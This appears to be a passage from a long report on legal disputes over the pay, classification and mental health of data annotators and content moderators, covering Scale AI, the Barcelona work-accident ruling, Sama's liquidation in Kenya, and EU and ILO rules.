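Public officials can avoid the problem because they have not signed the workers' contracts. San Francisco's city attorney sued WorkWhile, a gig-work company outside the AI industry, for treating its workers as contractors. That case also ended in a settlement, for $2.3 million (Jiménez, 2026, *Gig firm WorkWhile to pay $2.3 million to settle San Francisco lawsuit*), so it left no ruling for annotators to cite. The city could still bring a similar suit against a data vendor.

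### The federal inquiry into Scale

The US Department of Labor also examined Scale's pay and working conditions to check whether the company had complied with the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages, overtime and record-keeping. The inquiry had been running since at least August 2024 and also covered HireArt and the freelance marketplace Upwork, according to Gazetteer SF.

The US Department of Labor closed its investigation into Scale AI in May 2025, on the day Agape filed her suit. *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* (Babu, 2025) quotes Scale as "pleased with the update" and reports no finding for or against the company.

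At about this time, the Trump administration's Department of Labor stopped enforcing a 2024 rule on how to tell a contractor from an employee, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Labor Rolls Back Biden-Era FLSA Practices* (2025). It also told its investigators not to seek liquidated damages, which can double what a worker recovers, in cases that had not reached court. These changes may have made action against Scale less likely, but there is no public evidence that they caused the inquiry to end.

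The closure did not stop the Californian suits. The federal test is broadly whether a worker depends economically on the company, without the ABC test's presumption that workers are employees. A federal decision that Scale's workers were contractors would not have settled their status under Californian law, though a finding that they were employees could have helped annotators in states with weaker rules.

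### Has the work changed?

The settlement money is the only documented result of these suits for workers, and it still needed final approval when King & Siegel described it. McKinney had also asked for an order to stop the practices he complained of, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers*, but King & Siegel's account of the settlement includes no promise to reclassify anyone, pay for training or relax the time limits. The settlement period ends in February 2026, which limits who can claim but does not show that Scale changed anything then.

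The notices, opt-outs and wellness programmes can't be credited to Schuster either, because Scale said it already had them a month before the plaintiffs sued. The law firm Epstein Becker Green now advises employers to offer much the same things, along with medical monitoring and a procedure for investigating complaints. This shows that companies' lawyers have noticed the suit, but not that any vendor has followed the advice.

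Some evidence suggests that older practices have continued. In October 2026, months after the settlement period ended, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reported allegations that Scale was spying on people who train AI through Outlier. Close monitoring was one of McKinney's main complaints, so the report, if accurate, suggests that Scale could pay the settlement without ending that monitoring.

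AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* also describes unpaid time and low effective pay among Outlier workers outside California. It begins with a man in Brighton who noticed one of the platform's advertisements in December 2024. He would get nothing from the Californian fund even if he had done the same tasks as McKinney.

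## What have courts and labour authorities in other countries decided?

A Barcelona judge ruled in January 2024 that moderating Facebook posts had caused a man's psychiatric illness. In the Kenyan and American cases, courts have not decided whether the work causes such illness. Spanish courts have also ruled on moderators' pay, and the Catalan High Court is deciding whether more than 2,000 of them lost their jobs lawfully. In Ghana, lawyers announced two suits in 2025 but may not have filed them. These disputes concern social media, but data annotators could use several of the same legal routes.

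### Ghana's announced lawsuits

After the Nairobi review centre closed in 2023, moderation for Meta continued in Accra. eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana* reports that about 150 people worked there for Majorel, by then a Teleperformance subsidiary, at a site Meta had kept secret until shortly before.

In April 2025, Foxglove and a Ghanaian law firm, Agency Seven Seven, were reported to be preparing separate suits over psychological harm and wrongful dismissal. Tech Labari's *Meta Faces Lawsuits in Ghana Over Moderators' Mental Health* describes moderators who watched beheadings and a person being skinned alive, and who received minimal mental health support. Some said managers monitored their bathroom breaks and forbade them to acknowledge working for Meta.

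Some reports overstate how far the lawsuits in Ghana had progressed. AFP counted Ghana among the countries where moderators had brought legal action. But Graphic Online's *Facebook facing lawsuits in Ghana over impact of extreme content on moderators*, despite its headline, describes lawyers "gearing up for court action", and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's case page, *Ghana*, still lists the lawsuit as in preparation. None of these sources names a court or a filing date, and there seems to be no report of a hearing.

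Ghanaian law generally allows three years for a personal injury claim, so the lawyers have until early 2028 to file for someone injured in early 2025. They also have a reason to collect medical evidence before filing, because the moderators in Nairobi had produced so little.

The planned claims are against Meta's contractor, Majorel. If Meta is not added as a defendant, a Ghanaian judge would not have to decide whether it does business in Ghana or employed anyone there, questions the Kenyan courts have been dealing with since 2022. The moderators would give up the chance of collecting from Meta, but Majorel belongs to a large group that is still trading, while Sama is in liquidation. However, Majorel's parent company, Teleperformance, would not automatically have to pay its debts.

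The two sides also disagree about pay. Contracts that The Guardian saw set base pay at just over £64 (about $80) a month. Ghana's minimum wage was just under 20 cedis a day in 2025, so the base pay was a little more than twice the minimum for a month of full-time work. Teleperformance said moderators earned up to 16 times the minimum. Both could be true, because Teleperformance's figure is a maximum and presumably includes bonuses and allowances that many workers never received in full.

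### How a Barcelona moderator's illness became a work accident

The Spanish case began with an application for sickness benefit. The published judgment, Juzgado de lo Social nº 28 de Barcelona's *Sentencia nº 13/2024* (2024), uses the name Leandro for the worker. He joined CCC Barcelona Digital Services, part of the Canadian group Telus, in September 2018 and later moved to a queue called "high priority", which contained videos of suicides, torture and beheadings by terrorist groups. He had to watch each video in full, several times, to be sure he was applying the right policy.

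In May 2019 he went on sick leave with panic attacks and an intense fear of death. He was off work for 21 months.

Spanish social security classes an illness as either ordinary or work-related, and at first the authorities recorded his as ordinary. The law lists occupational diseases and the jobs linked to them, and content moderation is not one of those jobs. But an unlisted illness still counts as a "work accident" if the job was its only cause.

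In August 2020, Leandro asked the National Social Security Institute to reclassify his leave. The labour inspectorate investigated his working conditions, a medical panel recommended the change, and the institute made it in June 2022. CCC sued the institute, the insurer and Leandro to reverse the decision, and lost on 12 January 2024. Leandro therefore never had to sue his employer, and a public body had gathered much of the evidence before the case reached a judge. Lawyers said it was the first time a court had recognised that disturbing content had caused a moderator's sick leave, according to The Star (2024).

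CCC's medical expert gave several reasons to doubt that the job was the only cause of Leandro's illness. He had needed psychological help at 16, and a February 2019 record listed treatment for anxiety with agoraphobia. He had also worked for months before he fell ill, and none of the 22 accidents CCC recorded in 2019 involved psychological harm.

The accident figures prove little, because they would not include an illness recorded as ordinary. The manager of CCC's wellness programme admitted knowing that many employees were on sick leave. Leandro's medical history is a better argument than the accident figures. His experts said he had no psychiatric illness before the job and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, among other conditions. The judge accepted their view of the cause and wrote that nothing outside work appeared to explain the illness, but did not say why he gave so little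 weight to the help Leandro had needed at 16.

Reuters' *Spanish court rules Facebook moderator suffered work-related mental trauma* (2024) reports that Telus said it would appeal. No appeal ruling seems to have been reported, so the decision may not be final. An appeal on the medical evidence would be difficult, because the Catalan High Court (Tribunal Superior de Justicia de Cataluña) can revise a trial judge's findings of fact only when documents make an error obvious. The court explained this limit in *Sentencia nº 1539/2025* (2025), a case about a cleaner's fall.

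### Good counselling is no defence

CCC told the inspectorate that psychologists were available at all hours, that the high-priority queue was voluntary, and that only 5 per cent of the material was sensitive. Companies make similar arguments in the American and Kenyan cases, where such arguments can help show that an employer took reasonable care. They did not help CCC, because the court had to decide only what had caused the illness, and an illness can be a work accident even when the employer was careful.

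Spanish law also adds 30 to 50 per cent to a worker's benefits when the employer's safety failings contribute to an injury. The inspectorate proposed that Leandro receive this surcharge and that CCC be fined for a serious breach. CCC had first assessed the psychological risks of moderation in September 2020, almost two years after he started and 16 months after he fell ill. It had never offered him health checks. López Cumbre (2024), a Spanish professor of labour law, also notes that the employer may be liable for the surcharge.

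The surcharge could affect a company's behaviour more than the reclassification does. An insurer, Asepeyo, has to pay Leandro's benefit, but an employer must pay a surcharge itself and cannot insure against it. If the benefit were €45 a day, it would total €28,800 over 21 months (about 640 days), and the surcharge would add between €8,640 and €14,400. A firm might ignore that cost for one case, but several hundred cases would give it a good reason to assess the work before anyone started.

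Meta was not a party to the case, and the judge did not have to decide whether it controlled the work. A client can be liable for the surcharge, but only for its own failings. In the cleaner's case, a man on a short contract fell from an unsuitable ladder at a railway station, and the authorities added a 40 per cent surcharge to his benefits at his employer's expense. The Catalan judges repeated the Supreme Court's rule that a client is liable if the accident results from a breach attributable to it and within its area of responsibility. A client that outsources part of its main business has stricter safety duties, but it is not automatically liable.

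This rule would suit some annotation work better than the Kenyan argument about who the real employer is. A red-teamer in a Barcelona office might use a lab's interface that showed violent images at full size with no way to blur them. If she fell ill, she could argue that the lab had designed an unsafe tool, without having to prove that it hired her and set her pay. She would still have to show that the design broke a safety duty and contributed to her illness.

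### Which annotators could use the Spanish ruling?

Red-teamers and people who label violent or sexual material could make much the same claim as Leandro. The judgment describes risks beyond the images, including the pace of work, the volume, and the need to hide emotions. It also repeats a point from the European Union's workplace safety agency, that moderators become less accurate when companies monitor and rank them while showing them abusive content.

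Quotas and monitoring are common in ordinary annotation too, but a claim is much harder to win without disturbing material, because work must be the sole cause of the illness. If a man who compares customer service replies all day under a strict time limit became depressed, his employer could point to debt, a divorce or an earlier illness, and he would have no evidence as striking as a beheading video to counter them. Leandro's case would probably be of limited help to such workers. *Síndrome de burnout de moderador de contenidos en línea* (Igartua Miró, 2024) discusses it as one of burnout, but his diagnoses were much more serious than the word suggests, and the judge relied on what he had watched.

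### Equal pay for different languages

CCC's moderators also won a wage dispute. A Barcelona judge found that the company discriminated by paying up to 20 per cent more for work in French, Hebrew, Dutch and some Nordic languages than for the same work in Catalan, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, according to ElNacional.cat. Tot Barcelona's *Els tentacles de Meta centren el judici per l'acomiadament dels seus treballadors* (2026) reports that Spain's Supreme Court later sided with the workers.

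In a digest of recent Spanish rulings, Primera Lectura Ediciones (2026) writes that paying people differently according to the language they use is evidence of discrimination, and that it breaches the right to equality if the employer cannot justify it objectively.

The principle matters for AI training because labs need people to compare answers in many languages, and vendors often pay different rates for different languages. If two employees in the same office rate answers to the same medical questions, and the one working in Dutch earns more than the one working in Portuguese, the vendor would need a better reason than the going rate in the Netherlands. It might show that it could not fill the Dutch posts at the lower salary, though a court would also ask whether the difference was proportionate.

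Equal pay can be expensive. Raising the salaries of 1,000 people from €20,000 to €24,000 would cost €4 million a year before taxes and social contributions. A vendor might respond by raising everyone's pay, hiring fewer people in the more expensive languages, or moving the work to a country with weaker rules, as a Spanish union says Telus did.

### Two thousand dismissals and one missing contract

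Meta ended its Barcelona contract in an email dated 1 April 2025, and CCC dismissed 2,062 people after agreeing a package with the main unions. A smaller union, FIST, sued both the Telus companies and Meta. It wants the Catalan High Court to declare the dismissals void and order the workers' reinstatement. The court heard the case on 15 September 2026, after three failed attempts to hold the hearing.

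FIST says the closure was retaliation. Catalan News' *Catalan High Court hears case over mass layoffs of Meta contractors* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 claims were already pending against the companies, over issues including language-based pay and mental health. The workers' lawyer, Enrique Leiva, told the court that the closure came two days after the Supreme Court's ruling on pay became public, and called it a way to avoid raising salaries.

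The timing suggests that the ruling may have led Meta to end the contract, but the judges will need to know when Meta made that decision. If Meta decided before the ruling came out, the ruling cannot have been the reason, although the pending claims could have been.

It is also unclear where the work went. Catalan News says the lawsuit names Austria, Germany and Slovakia, while Tot Barcelona mentions Telus centres in Essen, Germany, and Riga, Latvia. Proof that the same moderation continued elsewhere in Europe would undermine any claim that the work had ended, but would not by itself show that the companies moved it to punish anyone.

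Like the moderators in Nairobi, Leiva also argued that Meta had effective control over the centre's daily work. CCC managers testified that they were in direct and constant contact with Meta. Former moderators said that Meta itself had told them about changes to its rules on hate speech. The moderators' account is weaker evidence of control, since any client may tell a contractor that its requirements have changed. Meta's lawyer, Paula Talavera, called the relationship with CCC "purely commercial", according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

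On 20 November 2026, the court suspended its decision in the case until it receives Meta's agreements with the Barcelona subcontractor (Solé Altimira, 2026, *La Justicia exige a Meta el contrato con la empresa que echó*). Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026) adds that the judges want the complete contract, in translation.

Justice Ongaya decided the Nairobi case without seeing the outsourcing contract, and his ruling was overturned on appeal. The Catalan judges have chosen to see the contract in their case before deciding, which is slower but safer. It could show who set staffing levels and targets, whether Meta could have individual moderators removed, and how much notice Meta had to give before ending the arrangement. Even if the contract is not made public, a judgment would probably have to describe the clauses that mattered to the decision.

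FIST estimates that a win for the workers could cost the companies more than €90 million, or roughly €44,000 for each person dismissed. The office no longer exists, so giving people their jobs back might be hard, and money would probably matter more. A ruling that Meta shared responsibility would be the first such ruling in these disputes to follow a full hearing. It would also be relevant to any lab that plans to end a large annotation contract in Spain soon after workers start complaining.

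More claims are likely. Barna News reports that a law firm is preparing a civil suit against Meta and Telus for the family of a former moderator who died by suicide in October 2026, and that the suit may join a collective action by about 700 others. A separate criminal case concerns alleged offences against workers' rights, but Meta is not formally charged in it. A woman who moderated TikTok videos at Majorel in Barcelona also brought a complaint in April 2025. Catalan News (2025) quotes its allegation that managers "knew perfectly" that moderators had severe mental health problems.

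### Ireland and Colombia

In Ireland, Chris Gray went to the High Court in December 2019 to sue Facebook's Irish company and CPL, the recruitment firm through which he had moderated posts in Dublin. He brought a personal injury claim, so unlike Leandro he had to show fault. Meta has argued in Nairobi that it is not present in Kenya, but it could not make the same objection in Ireland because its European headquarters are in Dublin. If an Irish court ruled that a platform owes a duty of care to moderators hired by another firm, the judgment would not bind courts in Ghana or Kenya, but their judges could consider it because they also work in the common law tradition.

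In November 2022, Colombia's labour ministry announced an investigation into Teleperformance, which moderated TikTok videos there, without waiting for a lawsuit. The announcement followed press reports of traumatic material, low pay and pressure on union organisers. The company's share price fell by about a third in a day. Within weeks, Teleperformance signed a worldwide agreement with UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, covering the right to organise and workplace health and safety.

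The ministry had made no finding against Teleperformance when the company signed, so pressure from investors and the union may have mattered more than the law. Organisers can still learn from this that a publicly listed outsourcing company can be more sensitive to the announcement of an inquiry than to a lawsuit that might last six years. A privately owned annotation vendor would not have to worry about its share price, although its clients might also see news of an inquiry.

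### Routes that do not depend on the client

Much of the delay in Kenya comes from trying to hold Meta responsible. Other countries have several ways around that problem, but each has limits for people who label data at home.

| Route | Example | Must a court find against the client? | Use to a freelancer at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work accident claim | Leandro in Barcelona | No | Possible if the country's scheme covers the self-employed |
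| Negligence claim | Gray in Dublin, and possibly Accra | Only if the client is to pay | Possible, but she must show that the vendor owed her care |
| Pay or dismissal claim | CCC's moderators | No, unless the workers want the client to share the bill | Usually only if a court treats her as an employee |
| Labour inspection | Colombia, and the inspectorate in Barcelona | No | Good if inspectors can challenge her contractor status |
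| Union bargaining | Teleperformance's agreement | No | Depends on whether the law lets contractors bargain |

A work accident claim is probably the best choice for an office worker who has become ill, because it requires neither proof of carelessness nor a decision about a foreign company. However, it compensates only one person at a time and cannot be used to make a lab change its instructions. Barna News notes that many of the Spanish proceedings over moderators' mental health have focused on the subcontractors, which may explain why they produced a decision sooner.

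Freelancers have a harder time, even in Spain. Someone there who rates a chatbot's answers about suicide for an American platform that treats them as self-employed might qualify for benefits, because Spain has required most registered self-employed people to have cover for work accidents since 2019. They would have to show that their illness was a direct and immediate consequence of the work, with no manager to confirm what they saw. They also pay for the cover themselves. A successful claim would bring them some money but cost the platform nothing, so the platform would have little reason to change.

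*Prevenció de malalties relacionades amb el treball* (2024), a bulletin on work-related illness from Barcelona's public health agency (ASPB), puts anxiety and depression at about 81 per cent of reported cases, so the people who handle such reports already deal with psychological illness routinely. About 87 per cent of the people affected had permanent contracts. This does not prove that freelancers are being left out, since most Spanish employees have permanent contracts anyway.

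Labour inspectors could do more for the woman in Valencia, because they can investigate whether a platform has wrongly classified its whole workforce. Spain's inspectorate fined the delivery company Glovo €79 million in 2022 over couriers it had treated as self-employed, without each courier having to sue. Spanish law now presumes that platform delivery riders are employees. That presumption does not cover annotators, but an EU directive on platform work extends a similar one to people who work online. Under the directive, a platform that directs and controls a worker has to prove that she is not its employee. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

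The directive protects people who work in the European Union. Someone in the Philippines who does the same tasks on the same platform would have to rely on the Philippine authorities, who would need some way to make a foreign company pay if it had no office or money in the country.

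## How have companies and governments responded?

Companies involved in these disputes have mostly ended contracts or moved the work, and few have announced better conditions for workers. Kenya's government has sided with the outsourcing companies' foreign clients. In August 2026, its parliament approved changes that would make outsourcing companies answer workers' claims, in effect shielding the clients. Three months later, news emerged that Sama, the contractor in the best-known cases, was liquidating.

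### Out of Nairobi

When Sama gave up moderation in early 2023, Majorel was due to take over the work in the same city. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* reports that Majorel had hired 230 people before the moderators sued that March, and planned to start work on 1 April or soon after. It had leased and equipped an office and brought some of its recruits to Kenya. Majorel said it had spent about 200 million shillings, roughly $1.5 million.

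The moderators disputed the terms of their dismissal by Sama. They said the company had ignored seniority and skill, and would pay them only if they signed a promise not to disparage it. Dismissal could also weaken their lawsuit because many of them were migrants who, according to a Kenyan news report cited by BHRRC, would have to leave the country and so lose access to justice.

The labour court's orders stopped Majorel from taking over, but they did not bring the work back to Sama. It is unclear how much of the work moved to Majorel's office in Accra, because moderators there may not have handled the same languages or posts as the Nairobi office. The orders probably influenced where the work went, because they blocked the only replacement Meta had ready in Kenya. They did not cause the split between Meta and Sama, which was announced in January, two months before any judge intervened.

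Scale AI left Kenya with less trouble. In March 2024 it closed Remotasks to workers there, who learned of the decision by email. It treated them as independent contractors, so it had no redundancy process to follow and no court blocked the closure. No known Kenyan lawsuit against Remotasks preceded the closure, so it is poor evidence that litigation drives annotation work away, though it does show how quickly a platform can leave a country.

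### Meta's second break with Sama

Sama kept doing business with Meta after it stopped moderating content in 2023. According to Tech-ish, Sama had labelled data for Meta since 2017, two years before it took on moderation, and relied entirely on annotation after giving up moderation. Sama told the labour court at the time that it had more than 3,000 staff, so the 260 moderators made up less than a tenth of its workforce.

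The next loss was much larger. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi on 16 April 2026, after Meta ended a contract that had supported a significant portion of Sama's operations there. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work. Annepeace Alwala, whose affidavit had been the company's main evidence in 2023, said that changes to clients' programmes were standard in the industry.

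TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* calls the work a content and data annotation contract and says that most of the 1,108 laid-off workers worked on it. Kamau (2026), in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*, describes the lost work as moderation, which seems to be a mistake because Sama had left moderation three years earlier. So this time Meta was withdrawing AI training work, and more than four times as many people lost their jobs as in 2023.

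According to the AI Incident Database, Meta paused the work and ended its contract with Sama after the annotators' accounts appeared and lawsuits and official inquiries followed. AI Directory reports Meta's explanation that Sama did not meet the company's standards, which could refer to Sama's handling of private footage from the smart glasses or to Sama's staff talking to journalists. HapaKenya suggests that Meta instead wanted some distance from the place where people reviewed the footage.

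The labour lawsuits are a less likely reason for Meta ending its contract with Sama. Meta kept buying annotation from Sama for almost four years after Daniel Motaung sued both companies, but ended the contract within two months of the Swedish investigation into the glasses. This suggests that a company can tolerate a slow lawsuit over working conditions more easily than a scandal about its customers' privacy at home.

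### What brought Sama down

On 9 November 2026, Perrigo reported in TIME that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. In a letter to creditors, the company cited lawsuits.

Lawsuits can ruin a company even if it never loses in court. Sama had been paying lawyers since 2022, and the petitioners were demanding billions of shillings. A bank or prospective buyer would have had to account for the risk that a court might award some of that, and clients may have avoided a vendor that kept appearing in the news. But no Kenyan court had ordered Sama to pay the moderators compensation, so damages cannot have exhausted its funds.

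The lost contract probably did more immediate harm. The 1,108 redundancies equalled more than a third of the staff Sama reported in 2023, and the company announced its liquidation less than seven months after issuing them. Silva found that a single client can account for up to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, which suggests that losing one can badly damage a vendor, although nobody has published Meta's share of Sama's revenue. Sama did have other customers. Tech-ish repeats Sama's claim that a quarter of the 50 largest American companies used its services, including Ford, Microsoft and Google. Either those contracts were too small to keep it going or some had ended too.

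Sama's managers also have a reason to blame the lawsuits, since the alternative explanation is that they let the company depend too heavily on one customer. Most likely, four years of litigation left Sama short of money and goodwill, and it could not then survive losing Meta. The company's accounts, which a liquidator will have to review, would show how much it spent on lawyers and how much revenue it lost.

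### What is left for the workers

A liquidator finds and sells what a company owns, then shares the money among its creditors, which can take years in Kenya. allAfrica's *Banda Homes Creditors Set for Fresh Meeting in Four-Year-Old Insolvency Case* (2026) describes a property firm whose case began in 2021. Its liquidator was still calling creditors to a meeting in November 2026, and the notice did not state how much money there was to share.

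Under Kenyan insolvency law, lenders with a claim on particular property are generally paid first. The liquidator's costs come next, then employees' claims for recent wages, holiday pay and redundancy compensation, up to 200,000 shillings (about $1,540) per employee. Tax debts follow, and the remaining creditors share whatever is left.

An annotator who has just lost her job may do reasonably well under these rules. If she earned 30,000 shillings a month for four years, the legal minimum severance of 15 days' pay per year worked would be 60,000 shillings, well below the limit. A moderator with a claim for trauma is in a much worse position, because damages for injury or violated rights fall into the last group.

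In a hypothetical case, 40 million shillings remain for that last group. If the labour court awarded the 183 petitioners all the damages they asked for, 50 million shillings each or 9.15 billion in total, and nobody else in the group had a claim, each petitioner would receive about 219,000 shillings (about $1,700), or 0.44 per cent of their award.

The moderators signed contracts with Sama's Kenyan subsidiary, but the group is based in San Francisco. Creditors of a subsidiary cannot normally claim the parent's assets, so money from the sale of Sama's American business would not automatically reach workers in Nairobi.

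The liquidation has therefore made the dispute over who employed the moderators more important. Once a court orders a company's liquidation, claimants need permission to continue suing it, but the contractor's insolvency does not give Meta this protection.

A liquidator also takes over the company's records, which could help the moderators. A liquidator has no client to please, so may be readier to hand over Sama's contract with Meta than Sama's managers were when the labour court was trying to work out what it said. But old emails and performance data could disappear if nobody pays to store them when the offices close, so the moderators' lawyers would be wise to ask the court soon for an order preserving them.

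### When does it pay to move?

Kenyan politicians worry that better protection will send the work abroad. Whether it does depends on a fairly simple comparison:

Net gain from moving = (extra hourly cost here − extra hourly cost there) × hours worked − cost of the move

In a hypothetical case, a court requires a vendor to provide counselling, paid breaks and sick pay, which together cost one dollar per hour worked. The vendor has 1,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, so it would spend $2 million a year on these protections. Moving to a country with the same wages but no such rules would cost $1.5 million once. The vendor would recover that cost in nine months and save a net $500,000 in the first year.

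The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures in it are invented too.

| Situation | Cost of moving | Yearly saving | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $1.5 million | $2 million | 9 months |
| 200 people work in rare languages, and relocating each one costs $10,000 | $3.5 million | $2 million | 21 months |
| New staff spoil $1.5 million of work while they learn | $3 million | $2 million | 18 months |
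| The other country requires protections worth 80 cents an hour | $1.5 million | $400,000 | 3 years 9 months |
| All three together | $5 million | $400,000 | 12 years 6 months |

On a one-year contract, any one of these changes makes it cheaper for the vendor to stay. On a two-year contract, the vendor would still move despite the rare languages or the untrained staff, but would stay if the other country had similar rules. Scarce skills can delay a move, but most of the reason to move disappears when both countries have similar rules, which one country cannot achieve alone, however good its courts are.

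Majorel's spending in Nairobi suggests that real moves can cost more than in the example. Its 200 million shillings for 230 recruits come to about $6,700 a person. At that rate, setting up a workforce of 1,000 would cost $6.7 million, which would take more than three years to recover. The figure is rough because it includes wages, accommodation and immigration permits, and because Majorel had an interest in telling the court that it had spent a lot. Majorel also bore the cost itself, and a client whose new vendor pays for the office and recruitment can leave for far less than this estimate, at least until the vendor raises its price.

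The length of the work also matters. If the same 1,000 people spent six weeks comparing chatbot answers, at 40 hours a week, the protections would cost $240,000. No lab would spend $1.5 million mid-project to avoid that. Once the project ends, however, the lab can place its next order in another country at almost no cost. A court therefore has more influence over a lab during a contract than between contracts.

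An extra dollar an hour would have raised pay by more than half for Kenyan annotators on the OpenAI project, who earned under $2 an hour. It would have added 8 per cent to the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. A lab that values the work could absorb such an increase, but a vendor competing on price might lose the contract before the lab considered paying more.

### A promise to outsourcing firms

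President William Ruto intervened in December 2024, three months after the Court of Appeal allowed the moderators' suits against Meta to proceed. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that he said Sama had come to him about its legal troubles. He told its representatives that the law had changed and that nobody would be able to take them to court again.

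Thirty-five tech workers, including moderators and people who work for ride-hailing apps, filed a petition against the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which was then before the Senate. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they argued that the Senate had failed to consult the public and described the bill as a response to the lawsuit against Meta and Sama. Both companies reportedly lobbied for protection after losing in September. The Majority Leader confirmed that technology firms had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

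Parliament approved amendments to the bill in August 2026, twenty months after Ruto's speech. According to Otieno and colleagues, the amendments require a company like Sama to answer its workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. In practice, this frees Meta, or any other foreign client, from legal responsibility. Their article, published in late October, does not mention the president's assent, which a bill needs to become law.

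Ruto told Sama that nobody could sue it any more, but parliament then voted to make companies like Sama the ones that workers must sue. Workers would be unable to sue the client, which usually has more money and sets the terms. A separate proposal to count remote outsourced workers as employees would not change this, because it might make an annotator working from home an employee of the local contractor, but not of the client.

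If the amendments become law, they may not end the cases against Meta. Kenyan courts generally presume that a new statute does not remove rights people already had, and the events in the moderators' petitions took place between 2019 and 2023. The moderators also rely on the constitution, which an ordinary statute cannot override. Opponents could challenge the statute for conflicting with the constitution or for lack of public consultation, and Kenyan judges have struck down laws for lack of consultation before. People who start moderating or annotating after the change would have a much weaker claim against a client.

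The bill is one of many links between Kenya's government and the technology industry. Otieno and colleagues counted at least twelve meetings, agreements and partnerships since 2023, with companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Starlink. The terms are often secret. On 13 August, the same month as the vote, the authority building the new city of Konza signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud business on training and the use of cloud services by public bodies. Amazon said that the agreement involved no financial commitment. Nothing suggests that Amazon asked for the amendments in return, and Otieno and colleagues do not claim that it did. They argue only that Kenyans cannot check what their government has agreed to. Victor Kiamba, a lawyer they quote, notes that the constitution requires public purchasing to be fair, transparent and competitive, which is hard to judge when the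 contracts are unavailable.

Kenya's courts and its data protection regulator have been less accommodating to Meta than its president and parliament.

### Jobs against liability

The case for protecting foreign clients is that it preserves jobs. Kenyan outsourcing depends on a few global technology companies, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*, and a decision by one of them eliminated more than a thousand jobs in April 2026. An annotator may prefer keeping a hard job at $2 an hour to having stricter regulation push the work to another country. The relocation example shows that this fear is reasonable for work that many people can do, but it is less convincing for work in languages such as Amharic or Tigrinya, because clients have fewer other places to hire.

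Former workers object that the government is protecting the wrong side. James Oyange, a former moderator, told Otieno and colleagues that the state had left them on their own. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. According to Ngugi, the Oversight Lab complains that the present model leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach. Sama's liquidation, which came to light about a week before Ngugi's account appeared, illustrates this problem well.

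The events of 2026 also weaken the jobs argument. Meta ended its contract with Sama in April, although no Kenyan court had made it pay the workers any compensation. Parliament voted in August to relieve clients of liability, after those jobs had gone. Gathimba writes that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has effectively taken Meta's side. If so, it seems to have gotten little in return, since the published accounts of the amendments mention no promise from any client to stay in Kenya, hire a minimum number of people or give longer notice before leaving.

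As a middle course, Kenya could release a client from further liability if it pays into a fund for unpaid wages and medical treatment, or makes sure that its contractor is insured. In the invented example, a levy of ten cents per hour worked would raise $200,000 a year from 1,000 workers. A vendor that spent $1.5 million to avoid the levy would need seven and a half years to recover the money, so few would try. The fund would be small compared with the sums the moderators have claimed, but it would still exist if the contractor failed.

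### Rules that cross borders

Firms have less reason to move work to another country if that country has the same rules, or if the client bears the duty wherever the work is done. International bodies have tried both approaches.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has been drafting standards for people who find work through digital platforms. In June 2025 its annual conference decided in favour of a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and left the final text and vote to the June 2026 conference. The draft covers platform workers however their contracts classify them. It deals with safety, pay, social security and the automated systems that allocate tasks or suspend accounts. It suits freelancers who rate chatbot answers at home better than a law written for factories does.

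An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and it normally takes effect a year after two countries have done so. One adopted in June 2026 therefore could not bind any country before the middle of 2027. As the relocation example suggests, a vendor would have a new reason to prefer Accra if Kenya ratified and Ghana did not. Vendors would have far fewer places to go if Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and the Philippines ratified together, though each government would still have to enforce the rules.

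The European Union's directive on platform work already sets common rules for member states. It creates a presumption of employment and limits how platforms use software to manage workers. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Because the same rules apply across the EU, a vendor gains little besides lower wages by moving annotation from Valencia to Bucharest. It can still send the work to Nairobi, and stricter rules in Europe might even encourage that.

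The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 instead requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and try to prevent them. This duty applies wherever the company buys, so if Meta moved its labelling from one African country to another, it would have to examine the new vendor in the same way as the old one.

The EU has narrowed this law, which companies do not have to obey until July 2029. Changes negotiated in December 2025 raised the thresholds for European companies from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. The law also covers foreign companies that earn more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are far above that threshold, and the most successful of the newer frontier labs may also be, but most data vendors are too small.

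Under the directive, a company that finds serious abuse at a supplier should also first try to correct it. It may suspend the relationship only as a last resort, after considering whether leaving would do more harm than staying. This would discourage clients from dropping a vendor as soon as its workers complain in public, but it would do little to stop a client that cites ordinary commercial reasons for leaving, whether or not they are the real ones.

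The narrowing weakened enforcement most. The original text would have given injured people a common right throughout the EU to sue a company for failing in its duties. The revised law drops that right and leaves such claims to each country's courts. Regulators can still fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be several billion dollars. An annotator in Nairobi could report her working conditions to a European regulator, and this could perhaps lead to a fine, but she would not receive the money.

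## How much frontier training data can these courts still reach?

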